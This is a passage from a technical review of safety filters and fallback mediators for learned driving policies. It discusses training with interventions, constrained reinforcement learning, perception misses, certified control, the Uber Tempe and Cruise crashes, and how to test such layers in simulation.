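Storing the proposed action treats the mediator as part of the environment. In that sense the record is accurate, since a request for +1 m/s² in this state does lead to gentle braking, but so does every other request above −0.28 m/s². *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* explains that such requests are therefore hard to distinguish for the critic, the network that estimates the value of each action. Its estimates may become biased, which slows training.

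Some algorithms instead calculate how a small change in the policy would alter the executed action. When the mediator substitutes a fixed fallback, a small change in the policy does not alter the executed action, so the policy receives no signal about how to avoid the intervention.

Storing the executed action gives the learner correct information about how the car responds to braking at 0.28 m/s², but none about the request for +1 m/s². If the network overestimates the value of that request, no experience corrects the error, and the policy may keep making the request. This method also suits only some algorithms. Q-learning can learn from actions another controller chose, but proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method, compares how likely the old and new policies are to choose each stored action, which assumes the old policy chose it.

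Penalizing interventions makes the requests distinguishable. A fixed penalty separates accepted requests from rejected ones but treats +0.1 and +1 m/s² alike. A penalty of 0.5 for each m/s² of correction would be 0.64 for a request of +1 m/s² and 0.14 for a request to hold the speed, so the policy would learn to make requests closer to the limit. Because interventions are far more common than accidents, the penalty doesn't have to be very large, and the variance problem that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues identified is much less severe. However, false interventions carry the same penalty, so the policy also learns to avoid safe actions that the monitor can't verify.

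*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019) combined two of these methods. When the policy chose an unsafe manoeuvre, the software stored that choice with a large negative reward. It then executed a safe manoeuvre and stored the real outcome separately. The learner drew half of its training data from the unsafe choices, however rarely they occurred, and half from ordinary experiences.

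*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* changes the intervention instead of the stored record. It uses the blending described earlier, in which the safe controller's weight σ rises with the danger. A small change in the request changes the executed command by 1 − σ times as much, so some learning signal remains until σ reaches 1. The policy's exploration noise shrinks by the same factor, so at σ = 0.5 its variance is a quarter of the original. The blend still needs its own safety proof.

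### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Masking avoids the credit problem because the learner chooses only among permitted actions, so the action it proposes is always the one executed. Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection in simulation, first on an inverted pendulum and later also on a quadrotor drone. Only the methods with a provably safe check guaranteed safety. Replacement performed best despite being comparatively simple to build. Adding a penalty for each intervention improved training.

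The result is surprising because projection keeps more of the policy's proposal than a fallback does. One possible reason is that projection leaves the system near the edge of the safe set, where the next proposal is likely to need correcting too, while a fallback moves it back towards the middle.

The ranking is weak evidence about which intervention to use when training a driving policy, because neither task involves traffic. Pushing a pendulum harder than necessary endangers nobody, but a car that brakes harder than necessary may be hit from behind.

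### Whether the filter limits what the policy can learn

In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that filtering during training need not reduce performance if the filter is the ideal one described earlier. Their proof addresses a common objection to such filtering.

The ideal filter passes every safe action unchanged, so the learner can still find every safe policy. Because the filter blocks unsafe actions, the best policy in the filtered environment performs as well as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training. Algorithms that converge in an ordinary environment also converge in the filtered one.

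In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside four walls. One safety filter accepted an action only if a simulated fallback could then bring the robot to a stop. It allowed no violations in any of five training runs per task. Another filter used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than the unfiltered methods. Policies trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

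On the circle task, the filter with the simulated fallback also made training much faster. Driving fast near the walls often leads to crashes, and the filter prevented those unproductive attempts. The benefit was smaller on the goal task, where the direct route was often clear. Ambiguous credit assignment can slow learning, but avoiding crashes can speed it up by more.

The obstacles were stationary pillars and walls, and stopping was always safe. Filters for traffic are stricter than the ideal filter, so the same reasoning guarantees only the best policy the filter allows. If the filter enforces RSS, for instance, the car cannot follow more closely than RSS allows, however much it trains.

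### How a policy comes to lean on the mediator

The theorem by Oh and colleagues covers only the actions that the system executes, not the ones that the policy proposes. Suppose a policy in the car-following example requests +1 m/s² in every cycle. With the barrier function in place, the car still slows to 15 m/s and settles 27 m behind the car ahead. A policy that requested exactly the permitted acceleration each time would produce the same motion and earn the same reward, so training would not favor it unless interventions carried a penalty.

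The difference appears when someone removes the mediator. The careful policy still follows at 27 m, but the other hits the car ahead after 5.7 seconds. Engineers can detect this reliance on the mediator by running the trained policy in a simulator without it.

Changing the mediator can also cause problems. If a fallback check with braking capped at 3.5 m/s² replaced the barrier function, the constant requests for +1 m/s² would cause the chattering described earlier, leaving the car safe but the ride unpleasant. Even a new response time in a distance rule changes the environment the policy learned in, so engineers need to retest the policy and mediator together.

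*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) therefore treats it as critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. Its policies learn from the consequences of interventions during training and come to avoid unnecessary ones. *FAITH* (2026) also trains the policy through the filter and adds no safety term to the reward. Both approaches can reduce interventions when an intervention reduces the policy's progress. In the example above, the policy does no worse when the filter intervenes than when it makes the correct request itself, so it has no such incentive to avoid interventions.

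A policy trained without the mediator performs worse than it could once the mediator is added, because the mediator changes what the policy's actions do. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by using a model of the environment and the mediator to retrain the policy in simulation before the system acts. For a car, that model would also have to predict how other drivers respond.

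In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) aim to make the filter unnecessary after training. They warn that a policy trained with a filter alone may never learn the constraint, so during training they both correct unsafe actions and add a reward term based on the barrier function. A humanoid robot trained this way avoided obstacles and climbed stairs without a filter. The method suits humanoids because their limited computing power and noisy measurements make a runtime filter difficult.

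Once the filter is removed, nothing checks the policy's commands, and the barrier guarantee no longer applies. In a car, the same training could make interventions less frequent while the filter stays in place to catch the remaining errors.

### Feeding corrections back in a roundabout

The roundabout study by Li and colleagues uses the mediator's corrections to train the policy. The policy receives 259 numbers describing the car and its surroundings, and outputs a target speed, a path curvature and two tracking weights. A trajectory generator turns the speed and curvature into a short reference trajectory, and a predictive controller calculates the acceleration and steering needed to follow it. The penalty for deviating from the reference grows steeply near an error bound, which shrinks over time at a rate set by the tracking weights.

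The barrier layer draws an ellipse around each vehicle and makes the smallest change to the command that satisfies the barrier condition for a minimum distance between the ellipses. If the correction changes the predicted speed and heading by no more than a threshold, the policy learns from its reward as usual. If the change is larger, the training step does not use the reward and instead moves the policy's average output towards the corrected state. One detail of the published formula is unclear, because it compares the corrected heading with the policy's path curvature, a different quantity.

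Li and colleagues compared six designs in the MetaDrive simulator. The last column measures sideways motion that can make passengers sick, and lower values are better:

| Design | Barrier layer | Success rate | Average reward | Sideways motion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone (PPO) | No | 67.50% | 156.74 | 2.216 |
| Policy with an ordinary predictive controller | No | 63.75% | 159.18 | 3.077 |
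| Earlier barrier-guided method (CBFG-PPO) | Yes | 77.50% | 161.59 | 2.863 |
| Trajectory generator with an ordinary predictive controller | Yes | 38.75% | 138.68 | 2.697 |
| Shrinking error bounds without the trajectory generator | Yes | 90.00% | 170.02 | 2.229 |
| Full design | Yes | 96.25% | 178.05 | 0.690 |

The design with a 38.75% success rate had a barrier layer but did much worse than the policy alone. A barrier layer doesn't ensure that the car completes its journey, because it keeps the car at a distance from other vehicles but doesn't keep it on the road or guide it to the right exit. Li and colleagues don't report how many failures were collisions, so the success rate doesn't show whether the barrier layer failed to keep that distance.

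The trajectory generator's effect also depended on the method it was combined with. Adding it to the earlier barrier-guided method halved the success rate, from 77.5% to 38.75%, but adding it with shrinking error bounds raised the rate from 90% to 96.25%. Li and colleagues explain that an ordinary predictive controller often reduces control effort by following the reference less closely. The policy then receives credit for a motion it didn't plan, which resembles the problem that interventions cause.

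None of the designs removes only the barrier layer from the full system, so the layer's contribution to that system is unknown. In the closest comparison, success is 13.75 points higher with CBFG-PPO than with the ordinary predictive controller, which has no barrier layer.

The abstract reports a gain of 6.25 points over the best baseline, the 90% design, which Li and colleagues built by removing a part of their own system. The gain over CBFG-PPO, the best method from outside the study, is 18.75 points.

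These rates come from smoothed training curves, and the researchers fixed the random seed, so the results don't show how much success varies between training runs. All six rates are multiples of 1.25%, as they would be if each were an average over 80 episodes. In that case, the full design succeeded 77 times and the 90% design 72 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The full design's lead over CBFG-PPO would be 15 episodes, which is harder to attribute to chance within a single run.

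### Training with a limit on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning tries to make the policy itself safer without correcting individual actions. Each episode has a reward R and a cost C, which increases with events such as collisions. The learner solves

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] ≤ d

where d is the cost budget. A common method, PPO-Lagrangian, subtracts a penalty λC from the reward. If the average cost in recent episodes exceeds the budget, λ rises, and if the cost is below the budget, λ falls, though never below zero. The designer therefore chooses a budget, and the algorithm finds the penalty weight.

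The limit applies to an average, so it permits severe failures if enough other episodes go well. With a budget of 25, a policy could incur zero cost in four episodes and a cost of 125 in the fifth. Oh and colleagues reject this formulation for systems where a single failure is unacceptable.

In *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), PPO-Lagrangian reduced the average number of violations (collisions or lane departures) per episode from 15.25 to 2.56 compared with ordinary PPO, but the success rate also fell from 71% to 63%. Hu and colleagues then added a network that judges whether the next five steps are safe and penalises the policy during training if they are not. This raised the success rate to 91% and reduced violations to 1.31 per episode. Some violations remained because the network influences only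 training and can't block an action on the road.

The cost signal in such simulators usually appears only when a collision happens, so the learner gets no direct warning beforehand. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) tried to supply one with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. Their method, VLM-Safe-RL, adds two CLIP scores to PPO-Lagrangian during training. A match with descriptions of good driving increases the reward, and a match with descriptions of danger is meant to raise λ.

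They tested the trained policies in MetaDrive with a cost budget of 25, and counted an episode as a catastrophe if its cost exceeded 100:

| Setting | Training runs per method | PPO-Lagrangian | VLM-Safe-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

The 12.2-point improvement on the hard setting has a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 21.8 points. Its size is uncertain because repeating the training with the same configuration changed the catastrophe rate by 8.2 points. Some of the gain may also come from cars that barely drove. VLM-Safe-RL had no cost and very little reward in 28.6% of episodes on the hard setting, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian.

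The evidence doesn't support the claim that CLIP predicted collisions. The danger score had almost no effect on λ, and in a separate racing simulation none of the CLIP scores rose before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming didn't measure advance warning in MetaDrive and couldn't determine which part of the method produced the improvement there.

The table also shows that training with an expected-cost constraint does not guarantee that a policy will meet it when tested. On the hard setting, 31.6% of the PPO-Lagrangian policies' episodes had a cost above 100. Costs are never negative, so the average cost must have been above 31.6, which exceeds the budget of 25 that training was designed to enforce. Both methods in the table rely on constrained training alone, with no mediator to stop the remaining dangerous actions, so the fall from 31.6% to 19.4% measures a change in the policy's own behaviour.

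## Errors in what the mediator sees and assumes

The proofs behind RSS, barrier functions and fallback checks rest on five premises, each of which can fail on an ordinary road: the check is correct, the measured state lies within stated error bounds, other road users behave within the limits the check assumes, the car responds as modelled, and the check finishes on time. If all five hold, a car with a mediator avoids the collisions the proof covers.

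### The five premises in numbers

A check can be wrong because of a programming error or because its specification is wrong. Engineers can rule out programming errors with a proof, but the proof can take years of work. *Certified Control*, by Chow, Richmond and colleagues, gives the example of seL4, a verified core for operating systems. It has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof took about 200,000 lines and 25 to 30 person-years. Such a proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong. For example, the RSS formula can give too short a distance when the rear car brakes harder than the front one, and code proved to match the formula would give the same distance.

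Barrier functions can allow for measurement errors if somebody can bound them. In the car-following example, suppose the measured gap may be wrong by 1 m, the car's own speed by 0.3 m/s and the closing speed by 0.5 m/s. The mediator then applies the barrier condition to the worst combination:

h = (45 − 1) − 1.8 × 20.3 ≈ 7.5 m

−5.5 − 1.8a + 0.5 × 7.5 ≥ 0, so a ≤ −1.0 m/s²

Without the error bounds, the limit was −0.28 m/s². As long as the true values lie within the bounds, a command that meets the stricter condition also meets the original one. However, the stricter condition makes the rear car keep a longer gap. Behind a car driving at 15 m/s, it would settle at about 29.5 m instead of 27 m, even if its measurements were perfect. This remedy works only for errors of limited size, so it doesn't help if the sensors miss a vehicle, because there is then no measured gap to correct.

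Assumptions about other road users fail in a similar way. Suppose a check relies on pedestrians staying on the pavement when they are away from a crossing. A person 1.5 m from the car's path who walks towards it at 1.5 m/s enters the path after one second. If the car is 20 m away and travelling at 20 m/s when the person sets off, it hits them at 8.9 m/s even if it immediately brakes at 8 m/s².

The car's response depends heavily on the road surface. After a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, police determined that the car involved could brake at an average of 0.92 g, or 9.0 m/s², on the dry road there. The table uses 8 m/s² for a dry road, as in earlier examples, and assumes 5 m/s² for a wet road and 1 m/s² for ice:

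| Surface | Stopping distance from 20 m/s | Gap needed if the car ahead, at 15 m/s, brakes equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 25 m | 10.9 m |
| Wet | 40 m | 17.5 m |
| Ice | 200 m | 87.5 m |

The last column assumes that both cars start braking at the same moment. Even though ice affects them equally, the 45 m gap in the example is far too short. The rear car would hit the front car after nine seconds, the same as if neither had braked.

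The racing monitor by Lin and colleagues assumes that its model of the car is accurate to within a set tolerance. A model monitor like Fulton and Platzer's can test this while the car is driving, but a car cruising at constant speed needs little grip from its tyres, so poor grip may show only when the fallback starts to brake.

Timing matters because the surroundings keep changing during sensing and computation, as Gao and colleagues point out. If the mediator allows 0.1 seconds between measurement and braking, it calculates that a car travelling at 20 m/s can just stop before a stationary obstacle 27 m away. If the delay is actually 0.3 seconds, the car travels another 4 m before braking and hits the obstacle at 8 m/s.

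### Misses that the planner and the mediator share

If the perception software in the car-following example fails to detect the car ahead, a mediator that uses the same world model as the planner has no gap to check. RSS, the barrier function and the fallback check all accept an acceleration of +1 m/s², even with stricter parameters. Allowing for hidden road users doesn't help either, because the software has marked the space as visible and empty.

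The same weakness can affect software that monitors the sensors. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the US road-safety regulator's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a supervised system that relies on cameras alone. FSD includes a function meant to detect when visibility is too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this function failed to detect common conditions such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before impact.

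NHTSA identified nine incidents, one of them fatal. It also found crashes in similar conditions in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. According to Tesla's analysis, a later update to the function might have affected three of the nine incidents. These cases don't give a failure rate, and NHTSA believes limits in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

The investigation covered an estimated 2.4 million cars, and in March 2026 NHTSA upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which often precedes a recall. It was still open in August, when NHTSA gave Tesla more time to answer questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). NHTSA closed a separate investigation of Tesla's remote driving feature because the incidents were rare and minor. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software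 Updates* (2026), Tesla had updated that feature to recognise blocked cameras better and to reduce errors caused by snow and condensation.

A separate sensing channel, such as a radar that only the mediator uses, can catch some of these misses, but the mediator then needs its own software to interpret the radar. Chow and colleagues want a monitor to be verifiable (simple enough to prove correct), honest (it intervenes only when necessary) and sound (it prevents collisions across a wide range of conditions). They argue that a conventional monitor can't be all three, because being both honest and sound requires perception too complex to verify.

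A simple monitor might brake when at least 10% of the points measured by a lidar lie within a critical distance. It would miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer than 10% of the points. With a much lower threshold, snowflakes could make the car brake on an empty road. Software that filters out snow would solve the problem, but somebody would then have to verify it.

### Certified control: evidence from the planner

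Chow and colleagues, mostly from MIT and the Toyota Research Institute, propose that the main driving software justify each proposed action by submitting a certificate to the monitor. The certificate contains selected sensor readings and, if needed, an interpretation of them, such as the position of the lane lines. Each sensor signs its readings cryptographically, so the driving software can choose which ones to include but can't alter them. The monitor accepts the action only if the evidence passes fixed tests.

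Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, and the design relies on this. To show that the lane ahead is clear, the driving software selects lidar points beyond the stopping distance. Each point is evidence that nothing blocked the laser beam on its way there. The monitor checks that the points cover the whole lane without large gaps. It needs no snow filter of its own, because a mistake in the driving software's filter leaves a gap that the monitor can detect.

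The permitted gap determines how wide an obstacle can be and still go unnoticed. One setting rules out obstacles at least 3.5 cm wide at 3.7 m, or 90 cm wide at 96 m, the stopping distance the paper uses for 70 mph (31 m/s). At 96 m, the certificate can rule out a car but not a motorcycle. Such a certificate is about 3 kilobytes, and the monitor checks it in tens of milliseconds.

The team tested the method on a one-tenth-scale model car. When they dropped confetti in front of it to simulate snow, the monitor accepted a certificate that left out the confetti points. They then made the driving software wrongly discard points from plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches. The monitor found the gaps and rejected the certificate. The monitor had 82 lines of code, compared with 2,231 for the software that produced the certificates.

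A second kind of certificate covers lane lines. The monitor checks that the proposed lines are parallel, the right distance apart, and matched to bright edges in the camera image. On recorded drives with openpilot, it caught several lane detection errors, which openpilot corrected within a few seconds. It also rejected certificates when queuing cars hid the lines or the paint had faded, and would have intervened unnecessarily. The paper gives no overall rates for either kind of error. Each check took about 0.18 seconds on a laptop, during which a car at 20 m/s travels 3.6 m.

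Bright reflections on a concrete barrier can also look like a lane line. To guard against this, the team added lidar points to show that the line lies on the ground. The monitor correctly rejected a line of tape on a raised platform. But it relied on the driving software's estimate of where the ground was, which was unreliable on steep or uneven roads.

Certified control still depends on the sensors. A lidar with widely spaced rows can miss a horizontal barrier arm, and a certificate based on shape can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock. The lidar certificate also covers only the present moment. A pedestrian may be about to walk into an empty lane, so the monitor would also need rules about movement, which Chow and colleagues suggest taking from RSS. They also assume that designers can justify the driving software's decisions with a logical argument, which is difficult for a single network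 that turns sensor data directly into steering commands.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test its automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car had been travelling at about 20 m/s, the same speed as in the car-following example. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed what the software had recorded:

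| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
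| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the pedestrian in time, and the system reported no faults. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, which showed that she was walking across the road. It also didn't account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its test operators told investigators that they encountered such pedestrians. A mediator that received these classifications and predicted paths would have had little reason to intervene until 1.5 seconds before impact.

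At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software recognised an emergency, which Uber defined as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or a jerk above 5 m/s³. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to take over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The rule therefore prevented hard braking when it could no longer avoid a crash but could still make it less severe.

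The car hit the woman at 17.4 m/s. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 22 m from her when the suppression began and was already slowing at about 1.2 m/s² for a planned turn. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits and with no further delay, it would have hit her at about 13.5 m/s. With the jerk limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 9.6 m/s. The delay and the original jerk limit both made the impact more severe.

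The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, with separate sensing, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no rule for choosing between two braking commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them, mostly by slowing enough for her to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to less than 4.5 m/s in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and the car was travelling close to the 43 mph (19 m/s) limit for the system's pedestrian function. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. In that test, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

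That left the operator as the fallback, and the software gave no alert when it began to suppress braking. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about one second before impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. It calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond.

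After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and agreed with Volvo on which braking command takes priority, so that Volvo's system could stay on. It also made its own software keep an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changes. When Uber tested the revised software in its own simulation of this known crash, the software started braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

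More recent crashes raise a similar concern about emergency braking that isn't always on. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two 2024 crashes in which Ford cars using BlueCruise, a hands-free Level 2 system, hit stationary vehicles at highway speed and killed three people. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight* reports that both cars recorded no braking or steering by the driver or the system just before impact. CBT News reports that the NTSB criticised Ford for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise was active. A safety argument can't rely on emergency braking that drivers can switch off unless the automation also stops working when the braking is off.

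### Misses and false interventions

Uber's concern about false alarms was reasonable, given how rare genuine emergencies are. Suppose a mediator checks for emergencies ten times a second, detects every genuine one, and starts a false alarm in one of every million checks. If a genuine emergency occurs once every 1,000 hours, the mediator makes 36 million checks in that time and produces 36 false alarms for each genuine one, so only 2.7% of its interventions are justified.

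Waiting for confirmation removes false alarms that disappear quickly, such as a brief reflection. The next table assumes that half of the remaining false alarms disappear every 0.1 seconds. The last column gives the impact speed for a car at 20 m/s that can brake at 8 m/s², if the alarm starts when a stationary obstacle is 25 m away:

| Wait before braking | False interventions per genuine emergency | Share of interventions justified | Impact speed |
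|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36 | 2.7% | 0 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 18 | 5.3% | 5.7 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 4.5 | 18% | 9.8 m/s |
| 0.5 s | 1.1 | 47% | 12.6 m/s |
| 1 s | 0.04 | 97% | 17.9 m/s |

With a wait of one second, as in Uber's system, almost every intervention is justified but comes too late to achieve much. The best length of wait depends on how much harm a false intervention does, especially when another car is close behind. In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. These rear-end crashes show that the car behind matters, though they don't by themselves show that the test cars braked unnecessarily.

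A mediator can also brake moderately while it waits. If the car in the table braked at 3 m/s² during a half-second wait, the impact speed would fall from 12.6 to 9.8 m/s. A false alarm that disappeared within that time would slow the car by at most 1.5 m/s, which is much less likely to surprise the driver behind. Uber's system did not brake moderately while it waited.

After the Tempe crash, Uber shortened the suppression period in steps and then removed it. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (11 m/s) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so the result is weak evidence about what would have happened at the speed of the crash.

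### A fallback that caused injury in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled over with her trapped underneath. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the events from reports that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

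The taxi's software had tracked the woman for more than 30 seconds. Almost five seconds before the taxi hit her, the paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software didn't account for collisions between other road users, and the taxi kept accelerating for most of the remaining time. When she entered its lane, she was 6.6 m ahead and the taxi was travelling at 8.2 m/s. According to Exponent, braking at that moment would have avoided contact. The taxi sent its braking command about half a second later, when it had covered roughly two-thirds of the distance.

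It hit her at 8.3 m/s, and a front wheel ran over her. The taxi stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact and set off again about 0.05 seconds later. The collision software had wrongly identified a side impact, and the taxi was designed to respond to one by pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. As it did so, it dragged her about 6 m at up to 3.4 m/s. The manoeuvre could have continued for up to 30 m, but the software detected unusual wheel slip and stopped the taxi without identifying the cause.

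Exponent found no hardware or software fault. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* lists three errors from Exponent's report: the system was wrong about where the woman was, which part of the taxi had hit her and where the taxi was. The fallback relied on the same mistaken information. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify them.

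The usual argument for fallbacks is incomplete because it assumes a stationary car is safe and covers only the path to that state. In this case the taxi was already stationary, and moving again caused further injury. A mediator could treat any movement after a collision as a new proposal and reject it until the software had accounted for everyone who was near the car before the impact. A person who disappeared from tracking would then count as present, possibly under the car.

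Koopman recommends a similar rule, along with a brief wait for a remote operator before the car moves. Staff at Cruise's remote assistance centre had connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Waiting can also cause problems, since stranded Cruise taxis had previously blocked traffic and obstructed emergency crews. Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have encouraged Cruise to design its cars to clear the road quickly.

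## Tests in simulation and on the road

Investigations like those in Tempe and San Francisco explain how a layer failed once. Engineers have to test a mediator many times, with and without each of its layers, to find out how often it fails and whether it prevents more harm than it causes.

### What to measure

Collisions are the obvious measure, but a car that barely moves rarely collides. Bombarda and colleagues tested several versions of their RSS check in highway-env, a simple two-dimensional traffic simulator. Each row below covers 50 runs of 100 seconds with the same trained agent on a single-lane road:

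| Mediator | Crashes | Average distance | Actions changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.97 km | None |
| Slows down if the gap is below the RSS distance | 0 | 0.89 km | 21% |
| Slows down if the gap is below the worst-case RSS distance | 0 | 0.08 km | 15% |
| Uses the RSS distance and speeds up when the gap is large | 0 | 1.44 km | 40% |

None of the four versions crashed, but the worst-case version moved the car only 80 m in 100 seconds. It also had the lowest intervention rate, because once the vehicle ahead is out of view, the check switches off and the agent itself slows to a stop. A low intervention rate can therefore mean that the car has stopped.

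A layered design needs at least these measures:

| Measure | What to record |
|---|---|
| Collisions | Number per run and per kilometre, with impact speed and fault |
| Missed hazards | Dangerous proposals that the monitor accepted or rejected too late |
| False interventions | Interventions against proposals that would have been safe |
| Intervention rate | Share of cycles in which the mediator changes the command |
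| Progress | Share of the route completed, and time spent stationary |
| Comfort | Jerk and changes in braking while the car is moving |
| Computing time | The slowest cycles as well as the average |

Missed hazards and false interventions are hard to count because someone has to determine what would have happened without the safety layer. In *CoSafe* (2026), Wang, Lu and colleagues first ran each driving system without a safety layer and recorded its violations, such as collisions. They counted an intervention as necessary if it came within the three seconds before one of these violations. Precision is the share of interventions that were necessary, and recall is the share of violations that were preceded by an intervention. *Argus* (2025), a safety layer that protects one car at a time, had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.88 with the driving network TCP.

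The three-second window affects the result. In the car-following example, a planner that keeps requesting an acceleration of 1 m/s² hits the car ahead after 5.7 seconds. The barrier function corrects the request immediately, more than three seconds before that collision, so this rule would count its first correction as unnecessary. The protected run also diverges from the unprotected one after an intervention, which makes later violations hard to match.

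*Dual Stress* (Chahine, Abanes and colleagues, 2026) used a deadline instead. An alarm counts only if it comes at least 0.1 seconds before the last moment when braking could prevent the collision. In the example, with braking at 8 m/s², that moment comes at 5.1 seconds, so an alarm at 5 seconds is just in time.

The researchers also allowed each monitor false alarms in the same share of harmless scenarios, 10%, because any monitor can catch more hazards by raising more alarms. In 2,000 simulated runs of a small model car, 309 collisions left time to brake. A set of 15 detectors based on distances and speeds gave a timely alarm in 47% of them. A single detector that measured how much the safety constraints hindered the car's controller did so in 69%.

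When CoSafe intervenes, planning the evasive trajectories takes 50 milliseconds on average, but at least 80 in the slowest 5% of cycles. At ten cycles a second, a cycle this slow occurs about every two seconds. Delays can increase collisions. When Chahine and colleagues delayed every measurement by 100 milliseconds, the number of collisions in which there was time to brake rose from 309 to 969.

### Which versions to compare

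The minimum comparison includes the following versions, all tested on the same routes with the same traffic and random seeds:

| Version | What it helps to determine |
|---|---|
| Planner alone | How much danger the mediator has to deal with |
| Mediator driving with its fallback alone | Whether the planner adds anything |
| Planner with the full mediator | How the complete system performs |
| Full system with one layer removed, repeated for each layer | What depends on that layer |

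Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, carried out much of this comparison. Their system, CLRE, adjusts a network's planned trajectory, partly to make more progress. It then rejects candidates that come too close to the predicted positions of other road users. A final layer limits the speed using a forward radar and smooths the braking. They removed parts of the system in turn on 36 routes in the CARLA simulator:

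| Version | Routes completed | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CLRE | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| Without the progress term | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Without the clearance check | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| Without the final layer | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |

The version without the progress term has by far the fewest collisions, even per kilometre. Hu and colleagues warn that its cars may have stalled before they reached the dangerous part of the route. Dividing by distance doesn't correct for this, because the danger on these routes is concentrated in a few places. The result for the clearance check is more convincing, since removing it hardly changed the distance driven but raised the collision rate by 70%. The comparison doesn't include a version that drives with the fallback alone.

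Removing one layer at a time can make overlapping layers look useless. Suppose a planner crashes 100 times without any safety layers, and two layers each prevent the same 80 crashes. With either layer removed, the system still crashes 20 times, the same as with both. Engineers therefore also need to test the planner with each layer on its own.

A safety layer can even increase collisions when the layer it depends on is removed. CoSafe uses a roadside computer to choose evasive trajectories for several automated cars together, which reduced collisions from 21 to 2 with TCP. When Wang and colleagues let each car choose its own evasive trajectory, the cars' choices conflicted and collisions rose to 82. A study that leaves out one of these versions may not show which layer was responsible for the result, as with the barrier layer in the roundabout results described earlier.

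### What each simulator can reveal

Some driving tests are closed-loop, so the car's actions change what happens next, while others replay recorded traffic. The most common ones suit different parts of a mediator:

| Test | Other traffic | Useful for | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| highway-env | Reacts according to simple rules | Errors in the mediator's logic, at low cost | Perception errors, tyre grip |
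| MetaDrive | Reacts according to simple rules | Training with a mediator on many road layouts | Real sensor faults |
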